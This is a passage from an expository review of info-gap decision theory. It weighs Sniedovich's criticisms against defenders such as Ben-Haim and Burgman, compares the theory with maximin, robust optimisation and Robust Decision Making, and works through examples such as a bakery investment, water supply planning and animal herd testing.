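An option can, however, survive some errors much larger than its robustness. Option B still works if the estimate is 50 too high or 40 too low. Its robustness is only 5 because that is the smallest error in any direction that could make it fail. High robustness therefore counts in an option's favor, but low robustness may only mean that the option fails at one spot near the estimate. When analysts use robustness to rank options, the estimate influences the result even if nobody believes it, because they measure every distance from it.

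### Burgman and Regan

The ecologist Mark Burgman, who co-wrote the rhino study, defended the method in a 2008 newsletter article, and Sniedovich answered him point by point in *Info-gap decision theory and the small applied world of environmental decision-making*. Burgman thought Sniedovich's definition of severe uncertainty was too narrow to be useful. Sniedovich replied that the definition was Ben-Haim's, which is a fair criticism of the theory's claims. But many managers have estimates that are poor without being wild guesses, and the objection to starting from a wild guess does not settle whether the method would work in their case.

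Burgman also argued that a manager eventually has to settle on one plan, such as building a fence, and will then want to know how wrong its assumptions could be before the outcome became unacceptable. This is a good use of the method, because someone who has chosen option B and knows it fails at 55 can watch for signs that the true value is near 55. Sniedovich objects that the analysis ignores everything beyond the first failure, but a warning about the nearest failure can still be useful.

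This use of robustness cannot justify the initial choice of A over B. Sniedovich points out that ecologists had adopted info-gap theory to find robust decisions under severe uncertainty, as in the rhino study, not to check decisions they had already made.

In 2014 Burgman and Helen Regan, lead author of the rhino study, wrote to the journal *Ecological Applications* that info-gap theory fills a gap in ecologists' methods. Sniedovich replied that there was no gap, since the stability radius had existed for decades. Whether the idea is new has little bearing on whether it works, and if anything, the stability radius's long record favours the mathematics. But that record comes mostly from engineers studying small disturbances around a known operating point, so it provides little evidence of how well the measure ranks options when the estimate is a guess.

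### When the estimate does not affect the ranking

Sniedovich's objection loses most of its force when there is one uncertain quantity and every option fails in the same direction. The bakery is such a case. When the owner needs a profit of 5, the oven fails if growth is below 0 and the shop fails if growth is below 0.375 per cent. If t is the point below which an option fails, its robustness is

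α̂ = ũ − t,

as long as the estimate is at or above t. The difference in robustness between the oven and the shop is therefore 0.375 − 0 = 0.375, whatever the estimate is.

| Estimated growth | Robustness of oven | Robustness of shop |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.5 | 0.125 |
| 1% | 1.0 | 0.625 |
| 3% | 3.0 | 2.625 |

Every estimate within the safe range of both options gives the same ranking. Measuring errors as fractions of the estimate would not change the order either, because it would divide both figures by the same number. The ranking is also right whatever the true growth rate is, because the oven earns at least 5 at every growth rate at which the shop does. No probability distribution could therefore make the shop the better choice for someone who cares only about earning 5.

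The robustness figures still depend on the estimate, which matters to an owner who wants to know whether the oven is safe enough. An analyst who only wants to rank the options can compare the points at which they fail, without calculating robustness.

The same reasoning works for any number of uncertain quantities if one option's success set contains the other's. Any info-gap set that fits inside the smaller success set also fits inside the larger one, so the option with the larger success set is at least as robust for every estimate and for every shape and scale of error, as long as the analyst uses the same info-gap model for both. For example, if two beams have the same shape and one is thicker everywhere, the thicker one can carry any load that the thinner one can (ignoring the beams' own weight).

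The result no longer holds when options can fail in two directions. Suppose one pump works at flows from 20 to 60 litres a minute and another at flows from 40 to 90. If the estimated flow is 45, the smaller pump has a robustness of 15 and the larger one 5. If the estimate is 55, the figures are reversed. Neither pump covers the other's whole range, so the choice depends on where the flow is likely to be.

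Choices like the one between the pumps are probably more common than choices like the bakery's. According to McCarthy, the assumed probabilities strongly influence the choice in most conservation decisions. The weed-survey rule in *Review 13* is only a partial exception, because the exact number of surveys still depends on the estimate.

### Trying several estimates

The analyst can repeat the analysis with several nominal estimates. If the same option ranks first every time, there is much less reason to worry about which estimate is right. If different options rank first, Sniedovich argues that the analyst cannot choose between them, because without likelihoods there is no basis for giving one estimate more weight than another.

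The analyst can avoid relying on one estimate, without needing likelihoods, by calculating each option's robustness at every estimate and choosing the option whose lowest robustness is highest. This is the same as using a single info-gap model whose sets grow outward from all the estimates at once. With estimates of 20, 50 and 80, option A has robustness values of 0, 10 and 0, and option B has 35, 5 and 24. The lowest values are 0 for A and 5 for B, so the analyst chooses B.

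This only helps if the estimates are spread widely enough. With estimates of 48, 50 and 52, the lowest figures are 8 for A and 3 for B, so A again ranks first. Three experts who have read the same flawed study might well give estimates that close together. The rule is also cautious, because one unusual estimate can decide the result.

Another repair is to drop the nominal estimate and measure the share of the whole range on which each option works, as Gasche and colleagues did in effect for fisheries. B ranks first on a range from 0 to 100, but A ranks first on a range from 48 to 58, because A works on all of it and B on only 90 per cent. The ranking now depends on the limits, which are also debatable. Counting shares of the range also gives every value equal weight, which brings back the problems of Laplace's rule. If nobody can set sensible limits, this approach is no less arbitrary than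 info-gap analysis.

A more modest repair is to report the estimate at which the ranking changes. For the rhino manager who requires a 9 per cent chance of survival, the reserve becomes more robust than captive breeding when the estimated probability of demographic accidents passes about 0.61. Biologists who disagree about whether the probability is 0.4 or 0.55 don't need to resolve this to rank the options, because captive breeding is more robust at both estimates. If they disagree about whether it is 0.5 or 0.65, they know to study whether it is above or below 0.61. With several uncertain quantities, the analyst would have to look for combinations of estimates that change the ranking, and would still need to repeat the search with different error scales.

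## Info-gap compared with maximin, robust optimisation and Robust Decision Making

Ben-Haim's 2006 book calls info-gap theory "radically different from all current theories of decision under uncertainty". Sniedovich disputes this and has proved that the info-gap rule is a case of maximin, Wald's rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is best. Ben-Haim replies that the two rules cannot be the same, because they sometimes lead to different choices. Both claims are true, because Sniedovich and Ben-Haim apply maximin to different payoffs.

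### Sniedovich's proof

Sniedovich uses a version of maximin in which the set of possible states, S(d), may depend on the decision d:

max over d of [ min over s in S(d) of f(d, s) ].

The key step is to make the horizon of uncertainty part of the decision. Suppose the decision maker chooses an option q and also declares a horizon α, in effect betting that the option will meet the requirement for every error up to that size. An imaginary opponent then looks for a value of u in U(α, ũ) that makes the option fail. The decision d is therefore the pair (q, α), the state s is u, and the payoff is

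f(q, α, u) = α if R(q, u) ≥ Rc, and 0 otherwise.

The rest of the proof takes three steps.

1. Fix both q and α. If the option meets the requirement everywhere in the set, the worst payoff is α. If it fails anywhere, the opponent picks that value and the payoff is 0.
2. Fix only q. Declaring a larger α raises the payoff until the set includes a failure, when the payoff drops to 0. The best α to declare is the largest one without a failure, which is the robustness α̂(q, Rc).
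3. Choose q. The highest payoff belongs to the option with the greatest robustness.

In the bakery example, suppose the owner needs a profit of $5,000. If the owner picks the oven and declares a horizon of 1.0, which is the oven's robustness, the payoff is 1.0. Declaring 1.1 would reduce the payoff to 0. The shop's best possible payoff is 0.625, so the best pair is the oven with a horizon of 1.0.

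The proof is correct, and it refutes the claim that info-gap theory is radically different from earlier theories. It is less useful for deciding which rule is better, because an analyst who is free to invent the payoff can write almost any rule as maximin. For example, the analyst could define each option's payoff as its expected profit in every state. Each option's worst payoff is then its expected profit, so maximin selects the option with the highest expected profit. Sniedovich's version of info-gap is less contrived, since calculating robustness does involve finding the worst case in each set. Ben-Haim accepts that maximin algorithms can often calculate robustness.

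### When the two rules lead to different choices

Ben-Haim compares info-gap with the usual form of maximin, which maximises the worst-case reward over a fixed set of possibilities. Suppose the bakery's owner assumes that the estimate of 1 per cent growth could be wrong by up to 0.8 percentage points. Growth could then be as low as 0.2 per cent. The shop would earn 3.6 and the oven 5.6, so an owner who follows maximin buys the oven. But if the owner needs a profit of 8, the shop has a robustness of 0.25 and the oven has none, so an owner who follows info-gap opens the shop.

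The owner might open the shop even while believing the error could reach 0.8. Neither option guarantees a profit of 8 at that horizon, but the shop reaches it over a wider range of growth rates. Whether this is sensible depends on the consequences of missing the target. At 0.2 per cent growth, the shop falls short by 4.4 and the oven by 2.4. The shop is the better choice if any shortfall would close the bakery, but the oven may be better if the lender would accept a partial payment.

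Sniedovich (2008), in *Anatomy of a Misguided Maximin/Minimax Formulation of Info-Gap's Robustness Model*, criticises a comparison of info-gap with maximin that Ben-Haim made with Lior Davidovitch. The comparison fixes the horizon of uncertainty in advance and omits the performance requirement, so the resulting maximin model does not match info-gap. The objection is mathematically fair, because a mismatch with one maximin model does not rule out a match with another. But, as Ben-Haim argues, an owner who judges options by their worst profit can still choose differently from one who judges them by a target.

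Ben-Haim also concedes that an observer can always describe an info-gap choice as a maximin choice. If the owner opens the shop, the observer can suppose they applied maximin with an assumed horizon of 0.25, at which the shop guarantees 8 and the oven 7.25. But an owner who thinks the error could be 0.8 should not start believing it is at most 0.25 just because that gives a more acceptable worst case.

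Ben-Haim (2008), in *Info-Gap Economics*, argues that the rules also demand different knowledge. Maximin needs the largest possible error, and extreme events are usually what people understand least. Info-gap needs the lowest acceptable outcome, which people may know much better. This is a real advantage when the requirement comes from outside, like a loan repayment. If the owner simply picks a requirement, the advantage largely disappears, because each requirement corresponds to an assumed horizon:

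| Assumed horizon | Best guaranteed profit | Option that guarantees it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 8 | Shop |
| 0.4 | 6.8 | Either |
| 0.8 | 5.6 | Oven |
| 1.0 | 5 | Oven |

An owner who applies maximin at a horizon of 0.8 makes the same choice as one who requires a profit of 5.6 and ranks the options by robustness. The two rules disagreed earlier because the required profit was 8, which corresponds to a horizon of 0.25. If the robustness curves did not cross, the rules would agree at every horizon and for every required profit that at least one option could meet.

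### Testing imported animals

Troffaes and Gosling (2011) prove in *Robust detection of exotic infectious diseases in animal herds* that this correspondence holds more generally. In their example, officials must decide how many animals to test in an imported herd of 250. An undetected infection costs 10 million units. If any animal tests positive, officials destroy the herd at a cost of 100,000. The cost of testing rises quickly, reaching 81,000 for ten animals.

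The unknown is the probability that any one animal is infected. Each info-gap set runs from zero to a horizon h, so the nominal estimate is in effect that the herd is healthy. For each limit on the expected loss, the table shows the most robust number of tests.

| Highest acceptable expected loss | Animals to test | Infection rate tolerated, per 10,000 animals |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 million | 2 | 2.1 |
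| 1 million | 4 | 4.3 |
| 2 million | 6 | 9.1 |
| 3 million | 10 | 14.8 |
| 4 million | 13 | 21.6 |

Officials who accept larger losses should test more animals, because a higher loss limit allows them to plan for higher infection rates, and at those rates more testing pays for itself.

Troffaes and Gosling compare these choices with Γ-minimax, a form of maximin for people who trust a set of probability distributions but no single one. For each option, the analyst finds the highest expected loss under any distribution in the set, then picks the option with the lowest such loss. Let L*(h) be that lowest loss at horizon h. The theorem states that if the officials set their limit at L*(h), and L* is rising at h, info-gap and Γ-minimax select the same options. Unlike Sniedovich's proof, this one leaves the original decision and losses unchanged.

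Info-gap and Γ-minimax can rank options differently when worst-case losses jump or stay flat as the horizon grows. Suppose option 1 has a worst-case loss of h up to a horizon of 1 and 3 + h beyond it, and option 2 always loses one unit more. With a limit of 3, both options fail just beyond a horizon of 1, so they tie under info-gap, but Γ-minimax correctly selects option 1. Now suppose option 1 loses nothing up to a horizon of 1, and option 2 loses nothing up to 2. At a horizon of 1, they tie under Γ-minimax, but info-gap correctly selects option 2. An analyst who finds a tie under one rule should check the other before concluding that the options are equally good.

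Another rule, maximality, only removes options that are clearly inferior. It rejects an option if some other option has a lower expected loss under every distribution in the set, and keeps all the rest. When the infection rate could be anywhere up to 14.8 per 10,000, every number of tests from one to ten survives. (Testing no animals fails because of an oddity in the cost formula, 1,000(m − 1)², which charges 1,000 for testing none and nothing for testing one.)

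Troffaes and Gosling prove that, as long as L* keeps rising up to h, every info-gap choice for a horizon up to h is also maximal at h. This means that no other option is better than that choice under every distribution considered. The assurance is modest, since it holds for testing one animal as well as for testing ten, and it does not remove the dependence on the nominal estimate.

The study also includes a conventional Bayesian analysis, with an average infection rate of 16 per 10,000 and a standard deviation of 10 per 10,000. The recommendation is again to test ten animals, at an expected loss of about 3 million. Troffaes and Gosling do not find the agreement very surprising, because the two analyses assumed similar amounts of uncertainty.

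### Robust optimisation

In robust optimisation, the analyst first fixes the set of possible errors, then looks for the decision with the best guaranteed performance over that set. Soroudi and Amraee (2019), in *Decision making under uncertainty in energy systems*, trace the method to work by Soyster in 1973. Robust optimisation is close to ordinary maximin but adds techniques for solving large problems and for making the worst case less extreme.

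One such technique is a budget of uncertainty, written Γ (unrelated to the Γ in Γ-minimax), which limits how many quantities can take their worst values at once. Suppose a grid operator expects 100 megawatts from each of three wind farms but thinks each could produce up to 40 megawatts less. The operator must supply 240 megawatts and can buy back-up power.

| Budget Γ | Guaranteed wind power | Back-up needed |
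|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 0 |
| 1 | 260 | 0 |
| 2 | 220 | 20 |
| 3 | 180 | 60 |

With a budget of 3, the operator prepares for all three farms to fall short by 40 megawatts at once. With a budget of 2, the operator assumes that the total shortfall will be no worse than if two farms were at their lowest output.

On a real grid with hundreds of generators, the operator would have to search for the worst combination of shortfalls for every plan under consideration. When the problem is linear, there is a way to avoid this nested search. If farm i can fall short by at most cᵢ, the worst total shortfall equals the smallest possible value of

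Γβ + Σ ξᵢ, where β + ξᵢ ≥ cᵢ for every farm, and neither β nor any ξᵢ is negative.

For the three farms with a budget of 2, the minimum is 80 megawatts, reached at β = 40 and ξᵢ = 0. Finding the worst case is now a minimisation, so the operator can combine it with minimising the cost of back-up and solve both as one linear problem.

An info-gap analyst would start from the back-up and calculate how large the errors could be. With 60 megawatts of back-up, the three farms could each fall 40 megawatts short before supply dropped below 240. With 20 megawatts, they could each fall about 27 short, and with no back-up, 20. The operator does not need to choose a limit of 40 first, but must still decide whether a tolerance of 27 is enough. If the operator has years of output records, fixing the limit first is reasonable and the result is easier to act on. For a new type of turbine, the tolerance is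 more informative, because the operator can compare it with each new measurement without redoing the analysis.

### Robust Decision Making

Researchers at RAND, an American policy research organisation, developed Robust Decision Making around 2000. It grew out of scenario planning, in which people work out how an organisation would cope with perhaps two or three imagined futures. In Robust Decision Making, a computer generates hundreds or thousands of futures, runs each strategy in all of them, and looks for the conditions under which a strategy fails.

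Mogensen and Thorstad illustrate it with a study by Robalino and Lempert (2000), who asked whether governments should add subsidies for energy-efficient technology to a carbon tax. The study had six main steps:

1. Robalino and Lempert built a simulation in which people and firms decide how much energy to use and which technologies to adopt. These decisions affect the economy, which affects later decisions.
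2. They chose three policies to compare: a tax alone, subsidies alone, and both together.
3. They used data and theory to limit the uncertain parameters. For example, they let the sensitivity of economic growth to energy costs range from 0 to 0.1.
4. There were far too many possible combinations to test, so they used a search algorithm to find 1,611 that could represent the rest.
5. They identified the five parameters that mattered most to the decision, varied those, and held the others at their average values.
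6. They calculated each policy's regret in each future, meaning how much worse it did than the best of the three policies in that future.

The combined policy could do better than a tax alone if people had varied preferences and either the technologies offered significant increasing returns to scale or people could learn about a technology by adopting it. Robalino and Lempert also mapped which policy was best for different probabilities of severe climate damage and of an economy with such learning and returns to scale. The combined policy was preferable when both probabilities were moderate or large, so a government could use this result without agreeing on exact probabilities.

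In the final stage of such an analysis, the researchers search the full range of possibilities for cases that contradict their recommendation. If they find any, they can design a better policy and repeat the analysis. Redesign is useful because ranking a poor set of options does not improve it, as the rhino example showed. Lempert (2025), in *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty*, describes the method's aim as better decisions rather than better predictions.

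Robust Decision Making can start without a single best estimate, but its results depend on how the researchers measure success. The bakery shows how much this can matter. The table compares the two options over the same range of growth, 0.2 to 1.8 per cent.

| Measure | Shop | Oven | Preferred option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest profit | 3.6 | 5.6 | Oven |
| Largest regret | 2 | 6 | Shop |
| Share of range with a profit of at least 8 | 66% | 50% | Shop |
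| Share of range with a profit of at least 5 | 89% | 100% | Oven |

The oven's regret is largest at 1.8 per cent growth, when it earns 10.4 and the shop would have earned 16.4. An owner who minimises the largest regret therefore opens the shop, while one who looks only at the worst profit buys the oven. Minimising regret makes sense for a government that voters will judge against what it could have achieved, but less sense for a bakery that has to repay a loan.

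The sample of futures can also influence the result. If an analyst counts the futures in which each strategy succeeds, a sample with many high-growth futures will favour strategies that do well under high growth. The sample then works rather like a probability distribution that nobody has justified. Reporting the conditions under which each strategy fails reduces this problem, because those conditions do not depend on how often they appear in the sample.

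### What each method needs in advance

All of these methods need some model of how each option performs. They differ in what else the analyst has to supply.

| Method | What the analyst supplies | Where an arbitrary choice can enter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximin | A set of possible values | The limits of the set |
| Info-gap | A nominal estimate, a family of sets and a critical requirement | The estimate, the relative scales of the errors, and the requirement if nothing outside the analysis fixes it |
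| Γ-minimax and maximality | A set of probability distributions | Which distributions to include |
| Robust optimisation | An uncertainty set, sometimes with a budget | The size and shape of the set, and the budget |
| Robust Decision Making | Ranges for the unknowns, a sample of futures and a measure of success | The ranges, the sampling method and the measure |

The choice of method should depend on which of these inputs people can defend. A water company with a legal limit on shortages can defend its requirement, even if it cannot say how bad droughts may become. An engineer whose supplier guarantees parts accurate to within 2 per cent can defend an uncertainty set and has little reason to use info-gap. If several governments disagree about both the goals and the best estimate, they may get more from a large set of simulations, because they can examine the results without first agreeing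 on either.

### Planning the water supply in Sussex

Roach, Kapelan and colleagues, in *Comparison of Robust Optimization and Info-Gap Methods for Water Resource Management*, tested two methods on a supply area in southern England. They combined 72 scenarios for river flows with 4 for demand, giving 288 possible futures over 50 years. A strategy was a list of new works, such as reservoirs and desalination plants, with a decade for building each one. It passed in a given future if the risk of a shortage was no higher than over the previous 50 years. (The existing system, run with the historical river flows, had 20 days of shortage in that period.)

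Their version of robust optimisation measured robustness as the share of the 288 futures in which a strategy passed, rather than looking for the best worst case. It used an algorithm that improved strategies over 500 generations to find the cheapest strategy for each level of robustness.

For info-gap, the team ranked the river-flow and demand scenarios by severity and arranged the futures in a grid. For each of 28,000 randomly generated strategies, they started at the median future and spread to neighbouring futures in which the strategy passed, until they could reach no more. The strategy's robustness was the number of futures reached. This is more lenient than a standard info-gap analysis, which stops expanding at the first failure in any direction.

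The info-gap strategies cost more at every level of robustness. Reaching even 2 per cent robustness cost more than £60 million, and none of the best-value info-gap strategies scored between 20 and 60 per cent. Roach and colleagues attribute this to a blocking effect. A strategy might fail in a future with an early drought but cope with one that is worse overall but has a later drought. If the future with the early drought lies between the starting point and the other future, the analysis may never reach the one where the strategy would have passed. Option B in the earlier example, which failed only between 55 and 56, had the same problem.

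Much of the difference in cost comes from how the team counted the futures in which a strategy passes. The info-gap search reaches only some of those futures, so a strategy's info-gap score can never be higher than its robust optimisation score. For example, a strategy that scores 70 per cent on info-gap may pass in 80 per cent of the futures. So if the team had applied both methods to the same strategies, info-gap could not have found a cheaper one at any given score. It would have been fairer to count all the futures in which each recommended strategy passed and then compare costs.

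The recommendations also differed in substance. The info-gap strategies regularly included a large new reservoir at the start, with a capital cost of £47.8 million. Robust optimisation repeatedly favoured an effluent recycling scheme for £36.7 million, with other sources added later. Both methods called for more new water early on than the company's own plan. (These figures come from the accepted manuscript, which predates the journal's *Erratum for "Comparison of Robust Optimization and Info-Gap Methods"* (2017).)

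Roach and colleagues repeated the info-gap analysis from a milder starting future and a more severe one, and the best strategies hardly changed, except at robustness levels below 50 per cent. This counts against Sniedovich's claim that the nominal estimate makes the result arbitrary, but only for strategies that work in most futures. If a strategy passes in a large connected part of the grid, all three starting points probably lie inside that part, and the search reaches the same futures from any of them. Roach and colleagues warn that the starting point could matter more in a more complex case.

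### Comparisons with Robust Decision Making

Hall, Lempert and colleagues, in *Robust Climate Policies Under Uncertainty*, compared info-gap with Robust Decision Making on paths for greenhouse gas emissions. In their model, the climate might respond abruptly once warming passed an unknown threshold. They found that the two methods led to "similar but not identical policy recommendations". The methods differed in the order of their analytical steps and in how they treated gains, losses and imprecise probabilities. The comparison is more credible than most because Robert Lempert helped to develop Robust Decision Making and Jim Hall had published several info-gap studies.

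Other comparisons have found larger disagreements. Roach and colleagues report that a 2013 study of water planning by Matrosov and colleagues found that info-gap and Robust Decision Making selected different best solutions. They also report that *How Should Robustness Be Defined for Water Systems Planning under Change?* (2015) found that different robustness measures ranked solutions differently. These disagreements show that calling a plan "robust" conveys little unless the planner also states the measure and the range of futures. They do not show which method is right, because each study judges the options by the methods' own definitions of robustness.

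In *Reviews of publications on Info-Gap decision theory* (2011), Sniedovich objected to a statement in a draft of the climate study that neither method gives "a strict ranking of alternative decisions". The review quotes advice from several info-gap papers to choose the most robust option. For a fixed requirement, Sniedovich is right that info-gap ranks the options. Hall and colleagues have a point when the requirement has not been set, because the robustness curves may cross and the decision maker then has to weigh performance against robustness.

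Sniedovich's more practical criticism is that the study did not need a local analysis. According to the review, the study compared four strategies, and the uncertain quantities could take only 2,662 combinations of values. That makes 10,648 results, few enough for a spreadsheet. The team could have looked up every combination in which each strategy failed, without first choosing one combination as the nominal estimate. To rank the strategies from those failures, they would still have had to decide how much weight to give each combination.

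## Does greater robustness mean a better chance of success?

Greater robustness sometimes means a better chance of success. If the more robust option works in every case where its rival works, it is at least as likely to succeed, whatever the probabilities are. But when each option works in some cases where the other fails, the more robust one can easily be less likely to succeed.

Info-gap theory faces a dilemma. If an option's robustness is unrelated to its chance of success, it is hard to see why anyone should prefer the more robust option. If the two are related, the analyst has made a judgement about probability in a situation where nobody trusts such judgements.

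Ben-Haim's writings support both answers. A 1994 paper by Ben-Haim, quoted in Sniedovich's *Reviews of publications on Info-Gap decision theory*, states that the error a design can tolerate "has no connotation of likelihood", and that judging how likely failure is without the necessary information "would be deceptive and could be dangerous". But in 2010 Ben-Haim recommended the more robust option because it "implies greater confidence in an acceptable reward". In 2012, Ben-Haim added in *Why Risk Analysis is Difficult, and Some Thoughts on How to Proceed* that large robustness can justify confidence in a decision and small robustness cannot. Other info-gap users appeal to plausibility, as Hayes and colleagues complained.

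Some of this is consistent with the 1994 paper, because people can know that one thing is at least as likely as another without knowing how likely either is. For example, a die is at least as likely to land on an even number as on a two, however it is loaded. Confidence in a single decision because its robustness is "large" is harder to reconcile with the paper, since it requires some idea of how large the errors tend to be.

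### Robust satisficing as a standard of rationality

*What Makes a Good Decision?* (Schwartz, Ben-Haim and Dacso, 2010) defends robust satisficing as a standard of rational choice that should replace maximising expected utility when uncertainty is severe.

Schwartz and colleagues give the example of a student with offers from half a dozen colleges. The usual advice is to score each college on everything that matters, weight the scores by importance and add them up. But the scores are guesses, and so are the weights, because a seventeen-year-old's interests will change. Nobody can put a meaningful probability on getting along with a roommate. Schwartz and colleagues advise the student to decide what would be good enough, then choose the college that would meet that standard under the widest range of possible futures. The aim is to "maximize confidence in an acceptable outcome".

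Simon's case for satisficing relied largely on the limits of human minds. Schwartz and colleagues say the limits are in the world, so even someone with unlimited powers of calculation would lack the probabilities. They therefore present robust satisficing as what a rational person should do rather than as a concession to human weakness. They admit that the boundary between having and lacking probabilities is blurred. A student would name a probability if pressed, but it is unclear whether the number would mean anything.

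Suppose one college's biology programme depends on a single famous professor and another's on six good ones. The first looks better, but one departure would ruin it, so a student who only needs a decent programme might sensibly choose the second. Now suppose the famous professor has a permanent post, while the other six are all paid from a grant that is about to expire. Most people would then choose the first programme, because they now think the second is more likely to collapse. The advice to choose the second was therefore attractive partly because of an unstated belief about what was likely.

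In *Reviews of publications on Info-Gap decision theory*, Sniedovich objects that info-gap theory cannot do what the article claims it can. The option the theory ranks first may not be the one that works in the widest range of futures, as with option A in the earlier example. The article also barely mentions that the method needs an estimate. Both criticisms are fair, so the defence of robust satisficing as a norm does not automatically extend to info-gap robustness.

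### When one option works wherever the other does

There is a simple case in which robustness and probability cannot conflict. Let S₁ and S₂ be the success sets of two options, and suppose that S₁ contains S₂. Option 1 then succeeds at every value where option 2 succeeds, and perhaps at some others. For any probability distribution P,

P(S₁) = P(S₂) + P(the part of S₁ outside S₂) ≥ P(S₂),

because no probability is negative. Option 1 therefore has at least as good a chance of success under every distribution, and it is also at least as robust, whatever the estimate.

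The bakery is an example of this case. With a required profit of 5, the oven's chance of success exceeds the shop's by the probability that growth falls between 0 and 0.375 per cent, the range in which only the oven earns enough.

Ben-Haim (2014), in *Robust satisficing and the probability of survival*, calls results of this kind proxy theorems, because they make robustness a stand-in for the chance of success. Ben-Haim (2011), in *When is Non-Probabilistic Robustness a Good Probabilistic Bet?*, gives three of them with full proofs. The one that covers the bakery has three main conditions:

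- The uncertainty comes down to a single number.
- A change in that number in one direction never improves the outcome. This direction must be the same for all the options. A farmer choosing between a crop that fails in drought and one that fails in floods has one unknown, rainfall, but the theorem does not apply.
- Neither the info-gap sets nor the true probabilities depend on which option the decision maker chooses. If opening a second shop would prompt a rival to open next door, the choice itself would change the odds.

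The theorem's claim that the more robust option has a strictly higher chance of success is slightly too strong. If growth could never lie between 0 and 0.375 per cent, the oven would be more robust than the shop but no more likely to succeed.

Ben-Haim applies the theorem to an animal looking for food. The animal is at a site that reliably yields 1 unit of energy an hour, and nightfall is one hour away. Another site should yield 1.1 units an hour, but that estimate is very uncertain. If the animal needs 0.9 units to survive the night, moving after 0.4 hours has a lower predicted yield than moving after 0.1 hours (1.06 units against 1.09), but it is more robust and more likely to keep the animal alive.

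Staying put is better than either, because it guarantees 1 unit. If the animal needs 1.05 units, staying means certain death, so it should leave at once. Neither choice depends on the estimate of 1.1. Ben-Haim uses the same reasoning to explain the proxy idea in plain language. If the result of keeping an old technology is certain, the decision maker knows whether it will meet the requirement. This reasoning is correct, but it doesn't require calculating any robustness.

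In the theorem, "success" means getting acceptable odds, not winning a prize. In Daniel Ellsberg's experiment, as Ben-Haim presents it, one urn holds 49 white and 51 black balls, and another holds 100 balls in an unknown mixture. Most people prefer to draw from the first urn whether the prize is for black or for white. Ben-Haim's explanation is that they want an acceptable expected reward, and the first urn guarantees one. Someone content with a 49 per cent chance of winning is certain to get it there. But if the second urn happens to hold 60 white balls, it is the better bet on white.

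### What the theorem leaves out

Even when the theorem holds, the maximised probability of success "might be very small", as Ben-Haim acknowledges. Suppose the town's largest employer is about to close. The chance that demand will not shrink might be 3 per cent, and the chance that it will grow by at least 0.375 per cent might be 2 per cent. The oven still has the better chance of earning 5, but it will almost certainly fail to do so. If the owner keeps the old estimate of 1 per cent growth, the oven's robustness is still 1.0.

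The gap between two robustness figures also does not show how much more likely one option is to succeed. Options with robustness of 1.0 and 0.625 could have success rates of 99 and 98 per cent, or of 90 and 10 per cent. An owner deciding whether to pay extra for the more robust option needs to know which of these is the case.

A single one-way requirement can also produce silly advice, because it ignores what is lost by going too far. One of Ben-Haim's examples is a traveller who must not miss a plane. Allowing more time is always more robust and never less likely to succeed, so a traveller with no other requirement should leave as early as possible. In another example, a central bank wants only to keep inflation below a ceiling, so the most robust interest rate is the highest one it can set.

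Once the traveller sets a limit on waiting, the guarantee disappears. Suppose the trip should take 60 minutes and the traveller will accept up to an hour's wait at the airport:

| Leaves before the deadline | Trip lengths that work | Robustness |
|---|---|---|
| 90 minutes | 30 to 90 minutes | 30 |
| 100 minutes | 40 to 100 minutes | 20 |

Leaving 90 minutes ahead is more robust than leaving 100 minutes ahead, but leaving 100 minutes ahead has the better chance of success if trips shorter than 40 minutes almost never happen and trips of 95 minutes sometimes do. The traveller could correct the analysis by letting the sets grow faster towards long trips than towards short ones, but the reason for doing so would be that long delays are more likely.

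Maximising the chance of success is the same as maximising expected utility when success is worth 1 and failure 0. So where a proxy theorem holds, someone who cares only about meeting the requirement can maximise expected utility by robust satisficing, without knowing the probabilities. This is a good reason to follow the advice of Schwartz and colleagues in those cases, but it also makes robust satisficing less of a rival to expected utility than they suggest. An owner who would be glad of a profit well above 5 has a reason, which the theorem does not cover, to consider the shop.

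### Options exposed to different errors

Ben-Haim accepts that greater robustness does not always mean a better chance of success, and shows why with a diagram. The two options' success sets overlap, but each includes a region outside the other. The more robust option has the larger safe region around the estimate, but its chance of success may be higher or lower than the other's, depending on how much probability lies in the parts that do not overlap.

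In one earlier version of the bakery example, the shop's profit depended on growth and the oven's on the price of flour. The shop could tolerate an error of 0.625 in growth, and the oven an error of 1.0 in the flour price. Suppose these errors are normally distributed around zero, with a standard deviation of 0.4 for growth and 1.0 for flour. The shop then misses the required profit about 6 per cent of the time and the oven about 16 per cent, even though the oven is more robust.

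Most choices between an established technology and a new one are like this, because each has its own unknowns. Ben-Haim's simple argument about innovation assumes that the old technology's result is certain. He then extends it to cases in which both results are uncertain and concludes that the more robust option is the better bet "in many situations". But when both results are uncertain, the success sets no longer fit inside one another.

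Ben-Haim suggests that the analyst can often combine several unknowns into one number. For the bakery, that number could be next year's profit, and more profit is always better. But profit has a different distribution for the shop than for the oven, so the third condition now fails.

In another of the three theorems, the sets and the distribution can depend on the option. Robustness then ranks two options by their chance of success if and only if the info-gap sets and the true distribution are "coherent". Coherence requires that one option have the higher chance of success, and that a second condition hold on how much room each option has left before it fails. Apart from ties, the second condition amounts to the same option being more robust. The theorem is therefore close to circular, since coherence is nearly the same thing as robustness and probability agreeing. An analyst who does not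 know the distribution has no direct way to check for coherence.

The remaining theorem is more useful. It applies when the options' outcomes have distributions of the same shape, shifted and stretched by different amounts, and the analyst scales the info-gap sets to match. Robustness is then the expected margin over the requirement divided by the spread of outcomes, and a higher ratio means a better chance of success whether the shape is normal, uniform or something else.

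In the portfolio from the discussion of nominal estimates, with estimated returns of 16 and 14, a requirement of 10 and circular sets, the most robust choice was to put 60 per cent into the first asset. If the returns are independent and normal with those averages and equal standard deviations, that split also has the best chance of meeting the requirement. But if the standard deviations are really 6 and 3, it falls short 8.5 per cent of the time, while a 27 per cent split, the most robust one for correctly scaled sets, falls short only 4.8 per cent of the time. For the most robust choice to also have the best chance of success here, the investor doesn't need to know the exact shape of the distribution or the overall size of the errors, but does need good estimates of the average returns and their relative spreads, which is a lot to know under severe uncertainty.

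Ben-Haim's answer to how anyone could choose the right sets without knowing the distribution is trial and error. Animals and firms whose methods happen to match the real probabilities survive more often, so those methods spread, even if nobody understands why they work. This is believable for an animal that forages every day, but it gives little help to someone who must decide once how to save a species. Ben-Haim claims that the theorems cover a very wide range of economic decisions but also admits that their conditions "need not obtain in practice".

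### Does counting futures bring probability back?

Mogensen and Thorstad raise a related worry about Robust Decision Making, which tests strategies across many simulated futures. Its users prefer strategies that do well in more of those futures, or under more of the probability distributions that fit the evidence. But when these sets are infinite, users need a measure to say which is larger, and such a measure looks very much like a probability distribution.

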